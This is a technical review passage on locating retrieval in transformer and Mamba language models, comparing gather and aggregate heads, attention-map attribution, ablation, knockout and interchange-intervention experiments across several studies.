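Two studies disagree about how much performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, depends on retrieval. Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads barely affected Mistral-7B when it answered exam questions directly, presumably because it was drawing on stored knowledge. But when Bick and colleagues disabled 20 gather and aggregate heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its MMLU score fell from 68% to 38%, while its average on tests of knowledge fell only from 69% to 65%. The results may differ because the models do, but also because the copy score used to identify retrieval heads would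 miss any head that finds the right option by reading a line break.

### Finding the pair in Llama

To find the two heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B one by one. Scores on knowledge tests declined steadily, but MMLU held up until they removed layer 17 (counting from 0), when it dropped sharply. They then kept layers 0 to 17 and tried removing each layer on its own. Layers 16 and 17 stood out because removing either one ruined the MMLU score but hardly changed the knowledge scores.

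Within those two layers, they turned off every head except head 22 in layer 16, a gather head, and head 24 in layer 17, an aggregate head. This gave the pruned model described earlier, which scores 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowers that score to about 25%. The pruned model averaged about 39% on knowledge tests with or without the two heads, far below the full model, so it did well on MMLU despite having lost much of its knowledge.

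The full model depends less on these two heads than the pruned model does. On lists of 20 key-value pairs, it answered 85.6% of questions correctly with all its heads, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. The aggregate head mattered more as the lists grew. In the pruned model, the two heads are enough to complete the lookup on top of the earlier layers, but in the full model other heads evidently do some of the same work.

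A single character in the prompt can change how concentrated retrieval appears. When the prompt ended in "is" and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the possible values, removing individual heads had clear effects with lists of only 20 to 30 pairs. When they added a space after "is", they needed much longer lists to see similar effects. They suggest that the space leads the model to spread retrieval over more heads. An attention map from one prompt format may therefore give a poor idea of how many heads retrieve in another.

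### The same pair in recurrent models

Bick and colleagues repeated the search in two models without softmax attention. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a Mamba-1 model, and Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives MMLU scores for the pruned versions, which keep all the earlier layers but only a few heads in the last two.

| Pruned model | Gather + aggregate heads kept | Both kinds | No gather | No aggregate | Neither |
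|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 channels | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

With one aggregate head, the pruned Llama keeps 98% of the full model's score. The recurrent models keep less even with more heads. Llamba keeps 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba keeps 86% with four, though each of its channels is much smaller than a head. Removing either kind of head takes only Llama close to guessing, although Bick and colleagues say this happens in all three models. The recurrent models still score between 36% and 42% with one kind missing, so the two kinds of head have less distinct roles in them. Some of the gathering may already have happened in earlier layers.

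The implicit maps have the same overall shapes as Llama's but are smoother. The attention of Llama's gather head stops fairly cleanly at the edge of a segment, while that of the recurrent gather heads spreads into neighbouring segments. The recurrent aggregate heads attend to the right line breaks but also to the tokens around them. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state, which makes it hard to give one token a large weight and the next almost none.

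Smooth maps put some weight outside the expected pattern. To test whether the pruned models need this stray weight, the researchers erased every entry outside the pattern from the heads' maps. Gather heads could then move information only within a segment and into its last token, and aggregate heads could read only those last tokens. MMLU accuracy stayed the same in all three models, so they don't need the stray weight for this task.

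This is much better evidence than visual resemblance, because the researchers changed the map and measured what the model could still do. However, they masked only the last two layers, so the earlier layers could still move information freely. The test therefore shows that the pattern is sufficient for the final steps of the lookup, but it doesn't show what happens before them.

Llamba degraded slowly as more heads were removed. Disabling the 30 heads that mattered most on the key-value task lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many heads each contribute weakly, and say that the model kept over 95% of its performance on both retrieval and knowledge tasks. But its perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word rose by 82%, and its accuracy on extracting facts from web pages fell by about a tenth, so the heads do matter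 for some kinds of text.

The researchers also say that Llamba has no individual heads as strong as Llama's, citing a ranking of the 50 most important heads in each model. The ranking printed for Llama-3.1-8B includes no head numbered above 23, so it leaves out head 24 of layer 17, although that model's heads are numbered 0 to 31. The printed ranking probably belongs to Llama-3.2-3B, which has 24 heads per layer. The pruning results are better evidence for the claim.

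### Depth, and putting one layer back

The pairs appear near the middle of the network, in layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama and Llamba, and in layers 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba. Llamba's agreement with Llama is not independent evidence, because its layers were trained to imitate Llama's. The query-focused heads in Qwen3-8B are also near the middle, in layers 17 to 20 of 36. But the heads that Gema and colleagues identified by measuring each head's contribution to the answer are mostly in late layers in several models, including the Qwen3 family. So the depth at which retrieval seems to happen depends partly on whether the score measures what a head reads or what it writes.

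A replacement experiment gives more direct evidence about which layers retrieve. Bick and colleagues trained each Mamba-2 layer of a new Llamba separately to reproduce the output of the matching Llama layer, then put the layers together. The assembled model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67% for Llama. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time, with no further training. Most replacements made little difference or hurt performance, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%.

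Almost all the benefit came from two of that layer's 32 heads. Restoring only head 24 gave 44%, and adding head 27 gave 50%, the same as restoring the whole layer. Restoring layer 16, which contains the gather head, gave no comparable gain. Gathering is local, so a recurrent layer may do it well enough, but choosing one distant line break among many is harder for it. Restoring layer 17 recovered only half of the lost score, and the rest of the loss may come from errors that build up across the other layers. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* builds on this concentration of retrieval in a few heads.

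Hybrids trained from scratch also seem to rely on attention for aggregation. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues picked nine attention heads that were important for MMLU, seven in layer 47 and two in layer 59. They set the last row of each head's attention map to zero, which stopped the heads from moving information into the final position without changing their output at earlier positions. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. The unmodified Mamba-2 layers could not make up for the loss. The experiment doesn't show which layers gather the information, a question that 2026 studies of hybrids examine more closely.

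The search method works best when the two heads sit in neighbouring layers, as they did in Llama. Bick and colleagues warn that the heads can also be several layers apart, with other steps in between. Removing whole layers is then less likely to reveal the pair, because removing an early layer damages many other abilities too and the drop in MMLU score no longer stands out. In such cases they recommend activation patching, a form of interchange intervention, which can trace information between layers while leaving the rest of the model in place.

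## What a map leaves out

Suppose the last row of a layer's map puts 90% of its weight on the position that holds the answer. The map shows how the layer weighted its inputs on that prompt. To conclude that the layer retrieved the answer, a researcher also has to assume that the position still holds the original token's content, that the layer took a meaningful amount from it, and that the rest of the model used the result. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. A researcher can also overlook a layer that does retrieve, because in some hybrids a layer that reads the answer can lose its attention to the target while the model still answers correctly.

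### Positions stop standing for their tokens

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained text classifiers in which a single attention layer pools all the words into one vector. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when the word changes slightly. With a recurrent network below the attention layer, the rank correlation was about 0.37 on film reviews and 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. They suspect that the recurrent network had already mixed the words together, so the attention weight at a position no longer applied only to the word there.

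Language models have the same problem in every layer after the first. Llama's aggregate heads attend to line breaks because earlier heads have stored whole lines there. In a Mamba layer, the short convolution can shift content by a position before the state stores it.

One remedy is attention rollout, which Ali and colleagues adapted to Mamba. They average each layer's maps over its channels, add the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the results across all layers. Suppose a late layer puts all its weight on the line break after "scallops:84", and an earlier layer's row for that line break has 0.5 on itself, 0.3 on "84" and 0.2 on "scallops". Multiplying the two gives the late layer a weight of 0.3 on "84". A product over the whole network doesn't describe any single layer, so to locate a layer it makes more sense to multiply its map only by those of the layers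 below.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that treating attention as a flow through the layers agrees better with gradients and ablations than raw attention does. But combining layers can blur the result. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models to translate and checked whether each translated word traced back to the right source word. For a small Mamba-1 translating from German, a score combined over all layers had an error rate of 0.68, compared with 0.46 for the best single layer. The two scores measured contributions differently, so layer mixing may not explain the whole difference.

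### Large weights on small vectors

What a position adds to the output is its weight times its value vector. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 adds 0.4. The raw map ranks these two positions in the wrong order. A norm-weighted map instead records the length of each position's total contribution across heads:

$$C_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_O W^{h}_V\, x_j \Big\rVert$$

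Here $x_j$ is the layer's normalised input at position j, $W_V^h$ produces the value vector in head h, and $W_O^h$ is that head's output matrix. Some versions add the residual stream to the diagonal entries. Pitorro and Treviso's map for Mamba applies the same idea to a recurrent layer.

Length ignores direction, however. If three positions contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the first two cancel and the output is (0, 1). The norm-weighted map gives the three positions 3, 3 and 1. An alternative that Pitorro and Treviso also tested measures how much closer each contribution brings the sum to the final output, and counts it as zero if it brings the sum no closer:

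$$C_{ij} \propto \big[\, \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1 \,\big]_+$$

$T_{ij}$ is the contribution of position j, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. In the example, this measure gives 0, 0 and 1. On the copying task, it did better than length in Mamba-1 but worse in Mamba-2, where it found 63% of the true sources and length found 74%, so neither measure is a safe default.

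For Mamba, SiLU makes the split into contributions approximate, and the error grows in deeper layers. In a 48-layer model, it rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Several scores place retrieval in the middle or late layers, where the maps are less exact.

### Weight on the first token

Attention sinks are the most common case of large weights that contribute little. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found that 15% to 97% of heads in the middle and late layers of the Pythia transformers put more than 10% of their attention on the marker that starts a text. The value vectors at a sink are usually small, so a large weight there can add almost nothing to the head's output.

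The heads themselves are not idle. Silencing them in Pythia-1.4B raised the prediction error on the first eight tokens after the marker by 2.22 nats more than silencing other heads did. (One nat means that the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7.)

A sink can also distort measurements of how attention changes with distance. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how average attention weight falls with distance in several transformers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the weight 80 tokens back was about 90% lower than the weight five tokens back. At exactly 100 tokens, it jumped to 3.7 times the five-token level because some of the positions they sampled had the first token exactly 100 places back. They left that distance out of their analysis.

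The simplest correction for an attention sink is to remove the first column and rescale the rest of the row, but this discards how much weight the head put on the remaining tokens. Suppose one head has 90% of its weight on the first token and 8% on the answer, and another has 99% and 0.8%. After rescaling, both have a target mass of 80%. A norm-weighted map avoids this problem because it shrinks the sink's column without inflating the others.

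### Averages and signs

Dangal and Shakya averaged each model's attention over every head and layer, and found that the rate at which this average fell with distance did not predict retrieval accuracy. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. The result is unsurprising, since an average over Llama-3.2-1B's 512 heads can easily hide the few that retrieve. It is a good argument against averaging, but little evidence about what a single head's map can show.

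Averaging implicit maps can also hide large entries, because entries can be positive or negative. Rollout for Mamba averages signed maps over channels, so entries of 0.8 and −0.8 in two channels average to zero. These entries do not cancel in the layer itself, because the channels feed different coordinates of its output. Within one Mamba-1 channel, however, the layer sums the maps for the N state coordinates, so cancellation there is part of the layer's computation. Absolute values should therefore come after the sum over state coordinates and before the average over channels.

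### Gates that the map holds fixed

An implicit map holds the decays, B and C fixed, which can hide most of a token's effect. Take one channel and two tokens. The first input is 5, and the layer writes it to the state in full. The second input, $x_2$, enters with a weight of 0.1 and also sets the decay to $1 - 0.5x_2$. With $x_2 = 1$, the output is

$$y_2 = (1 - 0.5x_2)\cdot 5 + 0.1x_2 = 2.6$$

The map has a weight of 0.5 on the first token and 0.1 on the second, so the second looks almost irrelevant. But setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise the output to 5, because the layer would no longer forget half of the first input. The full derivative includes this effect:

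$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_k} = W_{ik} + \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\partial W_{ij}}{\partial x_k}\,x_j$$

For the second token it is 0.1 − 2.5 = −2.4, where 0.1 comes from the map and −2.5 comes from the token's influence on the map.

The map divides up the output that the layer produced, since 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.6. The derivative predicts how the output would change if an input changed, and multiplying each derivative by its input gives 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1, not 2.6. A researcher needs the map to find where the fetched content came from, and the derivative or an experiment to find which tokens made the layer keep or drop that content.

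### Relevance propagation

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, built an attribution method on this distinction. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's score for its prediction and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. Ordinary gradients break that rule in three parts of a Mamba layer, and the researchers changed how the backward pass treats each one:

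1. In the recurrence, it treats the decays, B and C as constants.
2. In SiLU, it treats the number that multiplies the input as a constant.
3. Where the gate multiplies the recurrence's output, it gives half the relevance to each branch.

MambaLRP and a raw map both hold the gates fixed, but only MambaLRP follows a particular prediction through every layer and gives each input token a single score, which can be negative.

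To test the scores, the researchers removed inputs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. Higher is better:

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters | Photographs, Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.427 |
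| Attention maps combined with gradients | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 4.715 |

The first change mattered most. Removing it lowered the score on photographs from 4.715 to 0.144, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than 0.7.

The attention methods in this comparison used the plain implicit map, without the convolution or the gate. Wolf and colleagues found that adding those parts improved rollout from 18.8 to 12.8 in a similar test on photographs, where lower scores are better. Some of MambaLRP's lead may therefore come from including more of the layer.

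The ranking of the methods also depends on the task. In Pitorro and Treviso's copying test, MambaLRP found 20% of the true sources and the raw map found 22%. On another measure of the same test, where guessing scores 0.5, MambaLRP scored 0.40 and the raw map scored 0.84. In translation from German, MambaLRP did much better than the raw map, with an error rate of 0.50 compared with 0.84. In both tasks, the raw map came from a single well-chosen layer. Pitorro and Treviso's norm-weighted map of one layer beat both methods on both tasks.

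Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran a needle test, and MambaLRP's most relevant tokens matched the location of the passkey. That identifies the input the model used, but not the layer that retrieved it. Total relevance can't rank layers, because the method keeps it the same at every depth. A researcher could instead record how relevance is spread over positions before and after each layer. Only a mixing layer can move relevance from the last position to the passkey's position, so the depth at which it moves would point to the layers that carried the information.

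Maps can also look sensible to people without reflecting what a model uses. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps with recordings of where people looked in the same images. On natural images, the maps covered nearly the same areas as human gaze but had almost no linear correlation with it. Neither comparison tests whether the model relied on those areas.

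### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace also argued that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. In one negative film review, their classifier put a high weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, and the researchers constructed weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason would be misleading. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a few words in a medical record clearly indicated diabetes.

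In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, whatever earlier layers had done to those inputs. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed, then repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect, but in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the decision, probably because several sentences pointed to the same class. They also removed inputs one after another until the decision changed. For ten of 16 models, ranking the inputs by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by attention in more than half of the test cases.

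Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, so weights inserted by hand don't come from any model. Several attention patterns may also lead to the same output, in which case attention gives "an explanation; not the explanation".

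They also showed that some of the original tasks hardly needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, though it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. The researchers then gave the learned weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered, although on another medical task the weights from the differently trained model worked just as well.

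The dispute continues, but the common position is now cautious. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers often treat attention as a visualization aid. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a compromise that multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients.

Dangal and Shakya tested the question in models that generate text. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which increased the average weight on those tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and the effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour without controlling it. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they confirmed the increase in attention only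 five tokens back but measured its effects 40 to 90 tokens back. Applying the same change to every head could also help some heads and harm others. By contrast, masking a few dozen chosen retrieval heads can make a model fail the needle test completely.

### Which objections apply to a layer

Saying that a layer moved information from position j to position i is a weaker claim than saying that a word caused a prediction, so some of the objections apply less to it. Mixing in earlier layers matters only if the researcher also claims that the layer fetched the original token, rather than just information from that token's position.

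The argument from alternative weights is weak for exact lookup. A film review may contain a dozen words that each suggest the right label, but a list of random key-value pairs contains the answer only once, so a layer that attends to the wrong pair fetches the wrong value. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in Jain and Wallace's own results, shuffling the attention weights had a much larger effect on questions about news articles, the task closest to retrieval.

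Serrano and Smith's objection applies in full, because a large weight in one layer may have little effect on the answer. Redundancy is an even bigger problem for layers than for words. If layers 12 and 20 can each fetch the answer, both maps may show a large weight on it, yet removing either layer alone leaves the answer unchanged.

### Two nearly separate sets of heads

The state sink that Jiang and Zhang studied in Mamba-2 shows how hard it can be to identify which components cause a behaviour. Some heads take unusually large steps at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the start marker, so they write those tokens strongly into the state.

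The researchers selected heads whose step-size signal rose sharply at the start marker but at no other kind of boundary. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, this gave 254 heads, about 5% of the total. They then compared such selections with four other measures of a sink, one of them based on how long information survives in the state. They had predicted an overlap above 0.4, counting shared units as a fraction of all units on either list. The actual overlap was 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance.

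A different selection, based on the highest activations, shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first. Jiang and Zhang silenced each set, then repeated the test with the shared heads left working. The table shows the increase in prediction error in nats, compared with silencing random sets of the same size:

| Heads silenced | Start of text, 1.3B model | Line breaks, 1.3B model | Start of text, 2.7B model | Line breaks, 2.7B model |
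|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| First set without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Both full sets matter in every column, and the shared heads don't account for all of the effect. Which of the remaining heads matter depends on the model's size and on what it is predicting.

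The signal used to find the first set of heads also had little to do with their effect. Silencing the heads' outputs raised the error by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, while changing the token-dependent part of their step sizes moved it by at most 0.16, so the heads apparently matter for some other reason.

Silencing the first set in the 2.7B model also reduced success on a 1,024-token needle test from 30 out of 30 to zero. Silencing a random set of the same size had no effect, and neither did silencing other heads with large step-size signals. Retrieval therefore needs these heads, but the test doesn't show that they perform the lookup, because they may instead supply something that many later computations depend on. In a Mamba-1 model of similar size, silencing other units with large signals also destroyed retrieval, so the test didn't distinguish the selected units from those others.

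Two separate sets of heads can be in the same layers, so these results don't prove that layers are equally hard to identify. But "the layer responsible" implies that there is only one, and neither a map nor a single successful ablation can establish that. A safer claim is that removing a particular layer breaks a particular lookup on the prompts tested. Jiang and Zhang's check also works for layers. A researcher lists candidate layers using two different scores, then removes only the layers that are on one list but not the other. If that breaks the lookup, the other list was incomplete.

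## Experiments that test where retrieval happens

An attention map can suggest which layer retrieves, but to confirm it a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Most experiments of this kind use one of four tests:

| Test | What the researcher changes | What a clear result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a layer, head or channel | The model needs that part for this lookup |
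| Knockout | Sets chosen map entries to zero | The answer depends on what passes directly between those positions |
| Interchange intervention | Replaces an activation with the one from another prompt | That activation carries the information that differs between the prompts |
| Sufficiency test | Keeps the located parts and removes or replaces the rest | The located parts are enough, given whatever replaced the rest |

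The tests can disagree about the same model, because a part can be necessary without being sufficient, and the reverse.

### Removing a layer

To ablate a layer, a researcher usually sets its output to zero, so that the residual stream passes through unchanged. Measuring the drop in accuracy on a retrieval task after ablating each layer separately gives a ranking of the layers. But ablation removes everything a layer does, including computation unrelated to retrieval.

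Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, use a narrower version to rank the layers of softmax transformers. They set only one layer's query and key weights to zero. If the layer has no bias terms, every query-key score is then zero, and softmax gives each of the i available positions the same weight, 1/i. The layer still moves information but can't choose where it comes from. Its importance is the drop in average accuracy over three retrieval benchmarks:

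$$\delta(\ell) = S(\text{full model}) - S(\text{model with } W_Q^{\ell} = W_K^{\ell} = 0)$$

They treat the top quarter of layers as the ones that retrieve, and a drop near zero as a sign of redundancy.

One of Zhou and colleagues' results is a reason for caution about such a list. Further training on worked solutions to maths problems lowered Mistral-7B's score on a hard needle test at 64,000 tokens from 81% to 4.8%. Restoring the old query and key weights in the top-ranked quarter of layers raised it only to 5.4%, although the same repair works much better in hybrids. The researchers attribute this to weak long-context representations in the original model, but that model scored 81% on the same test. The damage may instead have been in lower-ranked layers, or in weights other than the query and key weights.

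Removing a layer can cause only a small drop even if the layer normally contributes a lot, because later layers can compensate. Suppose layer 12 normally adds 4 points to the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, and layer 20 adds 1. If layer 20 contributes more when the answer isn't yet in the residual stream, removing layer 12 might raise layer 20's contribution to 4.5. The lead then falls only from 5 to 4.5, so the measured effect of removing layer 12 is half a point, although the layer normally adds 4.

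Normalisation can have a similar effect without a second lookup. The model rescales the residual vector to a standard length before each layer and before the output. If removing a large contribution shortens the vector, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including weaker evidence for the same answer.

Removing layers in pairs can show whether one layer makes up for the loss of another. If accuracy drops 1 point without layer 12, 2 points without layer 20, and 90 points without both, each layer can make up for the loss of the other. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but it has 4,960 groups of three, and retrieval may be spread over more than three layers.

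Ablation can also implicate a layer that retrieves nothing, because later layers were trained to use its output and removing it damages their inputs. In the induction mechanism, removing the head that attends to the previous token breaks the lookup even though the matching head is intact. Removing layer 0 may make every later vector so unusual that the model fails at any task, not just retrieval. Replacing a layer's output with its average over many prompts, instead of zero, keeps later inputs closer to normal. It also helps to test the ablated model on tasks that need no lookup, as Bick and colleagues did with knowledge tests, and to compare the results with those from removing random parts of the same size.

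*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tests serial recall with prompts that repeat one token many times, with random tokens in between, and end with the repeated token. Models then give extra probability to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The researchers silenced the top 1, 10, 50 or 100 induction heads in four transformers. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, this reduced recall more than silencing the same number of random heads.

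In three recurrent models, they removed channels instead. They ranked each channel by its output times the gradient of the correct token's log-probability, ignoring the sign. The table shows how far the recall signal fell when they removed the top channels or random ones, with a minus sign where it rose:

| Channels removed | Mamba-130M: top / random | Falcon3-Mamba-7B: top / random | RecurrentGemma-9B: top / random |
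|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% / −92% | 11% / 36% | −17% / 10% |
| 5% | 98% / 6% | 93% / 11% | 68% / 43% |
| 10% | 94% / 58% | 90% / 39% | 97% / 59% |

With 1% of channels removed, there is no consistent pattern, and removing random channels nearly doubled Mamba's recall. The contrast between chosen and random channels is clearest at 5%. At 10%, ablating random channels also removed 39% to 59% of the signal, so much of the damage is no longer specific to the chosen channels. The ranking also gives a high score to any channel whose output affects the answer, including one that only carries forward an answer fetched earlier, so these ablations don't locate the fetching.

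### Cutting single entries of a map

Knockout removes only what a layer moves from one chosen position to another. In softmax attention, a researcher sets the score for that pair to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and redistributes that weight to the other positions. An implicit map has no softmax, so setting $W_{ij}$ to zero subtracts $W_{ij}x_j$ from the output at position i.

In Mamba, cutting one entry of the attention map can leave some of a token's information in place. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, point out that the short convolution in Mamba-2.8B spans four tokens. The recurrence's inputs at positions j+1, j+2 and j+3 therefore also contain part of token j. Cutting only the entry for position j leaves token j's information in the other three inputs, and cutting all four entries also removes the layer's information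 about three neighbouring tokens.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut single entries anyway and found patterns that partly match those in transformers. They used 672 statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in the main comparison completed correctly. They zeroed all the entries that carry information to the last token from the subject ("Beats Music"), the relation ("is owned by"), the first token or the last token itself. They did this in a sliding window of nine consecutive layers and recorded how the probability of the correct word changed.

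In every model, cutting off the subject did the most consistent damage in layers somewhat past the middle. The relation tokens mattered in late layers of the Mamba models but in very early layers of GPT-2. GPT-2 also depended on the first token, unlike the Mamba models. The subject mattered in the same way in larger transformers from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, and nearly all of them depended on the first token too.

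A nine-layer window can't single out one critical layer, because that layer would lower the probability in all nine windows that contain it. In Mamba-130M, nine layers are also 37.5% of the network. With smaller windows, the effects were weaker but were concentrated in short runs of layers, which suggests a few layers matter more than their neighbours. Endy and colleagues recommend smaller windows for smaller models.

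They also cut the subject's entries in only some channels. Cutting them in the third of the channels with the slowest learned decay had nearly the same effect as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the third with the fastest decay had almost no effect. This fits the earlier finding that a minority of channels carry most long-range information.

In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's entry for itself across the final nine layers raised the correct word's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been. This result remains unexplained. The intervention evidently does more than block information, so a change in probability after a knockout doesn't always mean that a source of information is missing.

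These experiments are also only indirect evidence about content-based retrieval. The word "Apple" does not appear in the prompt about Beats Music, so the model has to supply it from its weights. The knockout shows where information about the subject reaches the last token, not where a query matches a key in the prompt. In Mamba, the convolution also spreads information about the subject into the next three positions, so some of the relation tokens' importance may come from the subject.

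### Restoring a corrupted key

An interchange intervention can follow a key-value lookup more directly. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models of seven designs on associative recall, with 32 pairs in each prompt and a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They tried five vector lengths, or widths, and tuned the learning rate for each design. In the prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3, the test works as follows:

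1. Run the original prompt and save the vectors that enter layer 1, the second layer.
2. Replace the first C with another key. The final C no longer matches anything, and the probability of 3 collapses.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but put back the saved vector at one position as it enters layer 1.
4. Check whether the probability of 3 recovers.

The position that restores the answer shows how much of the lookup layer 0 completed. If it is the value (the 3), layer 0 copied the key's identity there and layer 1 still has to find that position, which is the induction mechanism. If it is the query (the final C), layer 0 already did the retrieval. If it is the key's own position, layer 0 did not move the information, and layer 1 does the whole lookup.

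The table gives the average probability of the right answer. Guessing among the 32 values in the prompt would give about 3%.

| Model and width | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 256 | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based, 256 | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba, 256 | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
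| DeltaNet, 256 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena, 256 | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| Mamba, 32 | 74.4% | 3.2% | 70.9% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Attention and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, both recover only at the value. Mamba at width 256 recovers completely, but only at the query, so retrieval has already happened in its layer 0. DeltaNet and Hyena, which is built on long convolutions, also retrieve in layer 0, though Hyena does so poorly. The other two designs, H3 and a plain gated convolution, failed to learn the task.

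At width 32, however, Mamba recovers at the key, so retrieval happens in layer 1 instead. A location found in one trained model may therefore not hold for another, even one with the same architecture and task.

In a deeper model, a researcher can repeat the test at every layer to find where recovery moves to the query position. The layer just before that point is the best candidate for the lookup. The method works less well when the information is spread over several positions or arrives over several layers, because restoring a single vector is not enough in those cases.

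It also detects only what differs between the two prompts, and here both contain the 3. If layer 0 had given the query position only a pointer to the 3, restoring that vector would still bring back the answer, because layer 1 could use the pointer to retrieve the value. Changing the value as well as the key in the corrupted prompt would show whether layer 0 supplied the value or only a pointer. With the vector restored, the model would still output 3 only if layer 0 had already retrieved it.

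### What a map of the recurrence misses

At width 256, Mamba's layer 0 does the whole lookup, and its short convolution links each key to its value, as in the simplified layer that Koren and colleagues analysed. Arora and colleagues trained Mamba models with convolutions spanning one to four tokens, and with no convolution. The models learned associative recall when the convolution spanned at least two tokens, enough to include the previous one, and failed otherwise. The Based model also failed when the researchers replaced its short convolution with a long one.

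To see what the convolution does in a trained model, they corrupted the key again but restored only the convolution's output at one position. In nine of their ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, restoring the output of layer 0's convolution at the next key, the token just after the value, brought back the answer. In the tenth, a model of width 32, restoring the output of layer 1's convolution at the value did so.

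In "A 2 C 3 F 9", the key after 3 is F. A four-token convolution at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so the vector it passes to the recurrence can hold both the key C and its value. The recurrence then only has to fetch that vector. Its implicit map should therefore peak on F, an unrelated key, and the target mass on the 3 could be close to zero even in a layer that recalls correctly. The map would not show how C and 3 were linked, because the convolution linked them before the recurrence.

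Folding the convolution into the map would move some of the weight back to C and 3. The shuffle test would still work, because the peak moves with the right pair even if it is always one token late.

Mamba can also make the link without the convolution. Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which a key and its value can be any number of tokens apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba without the convolution still learned this task, scoring 93.4% at width 256, slightly above Based. This time, restoring the value position brought back most of the lost performance, so these models had learned a two-layer induction mechanism like the transformer's. Mamba models with the convolution still mostly retrieved within a single layer.

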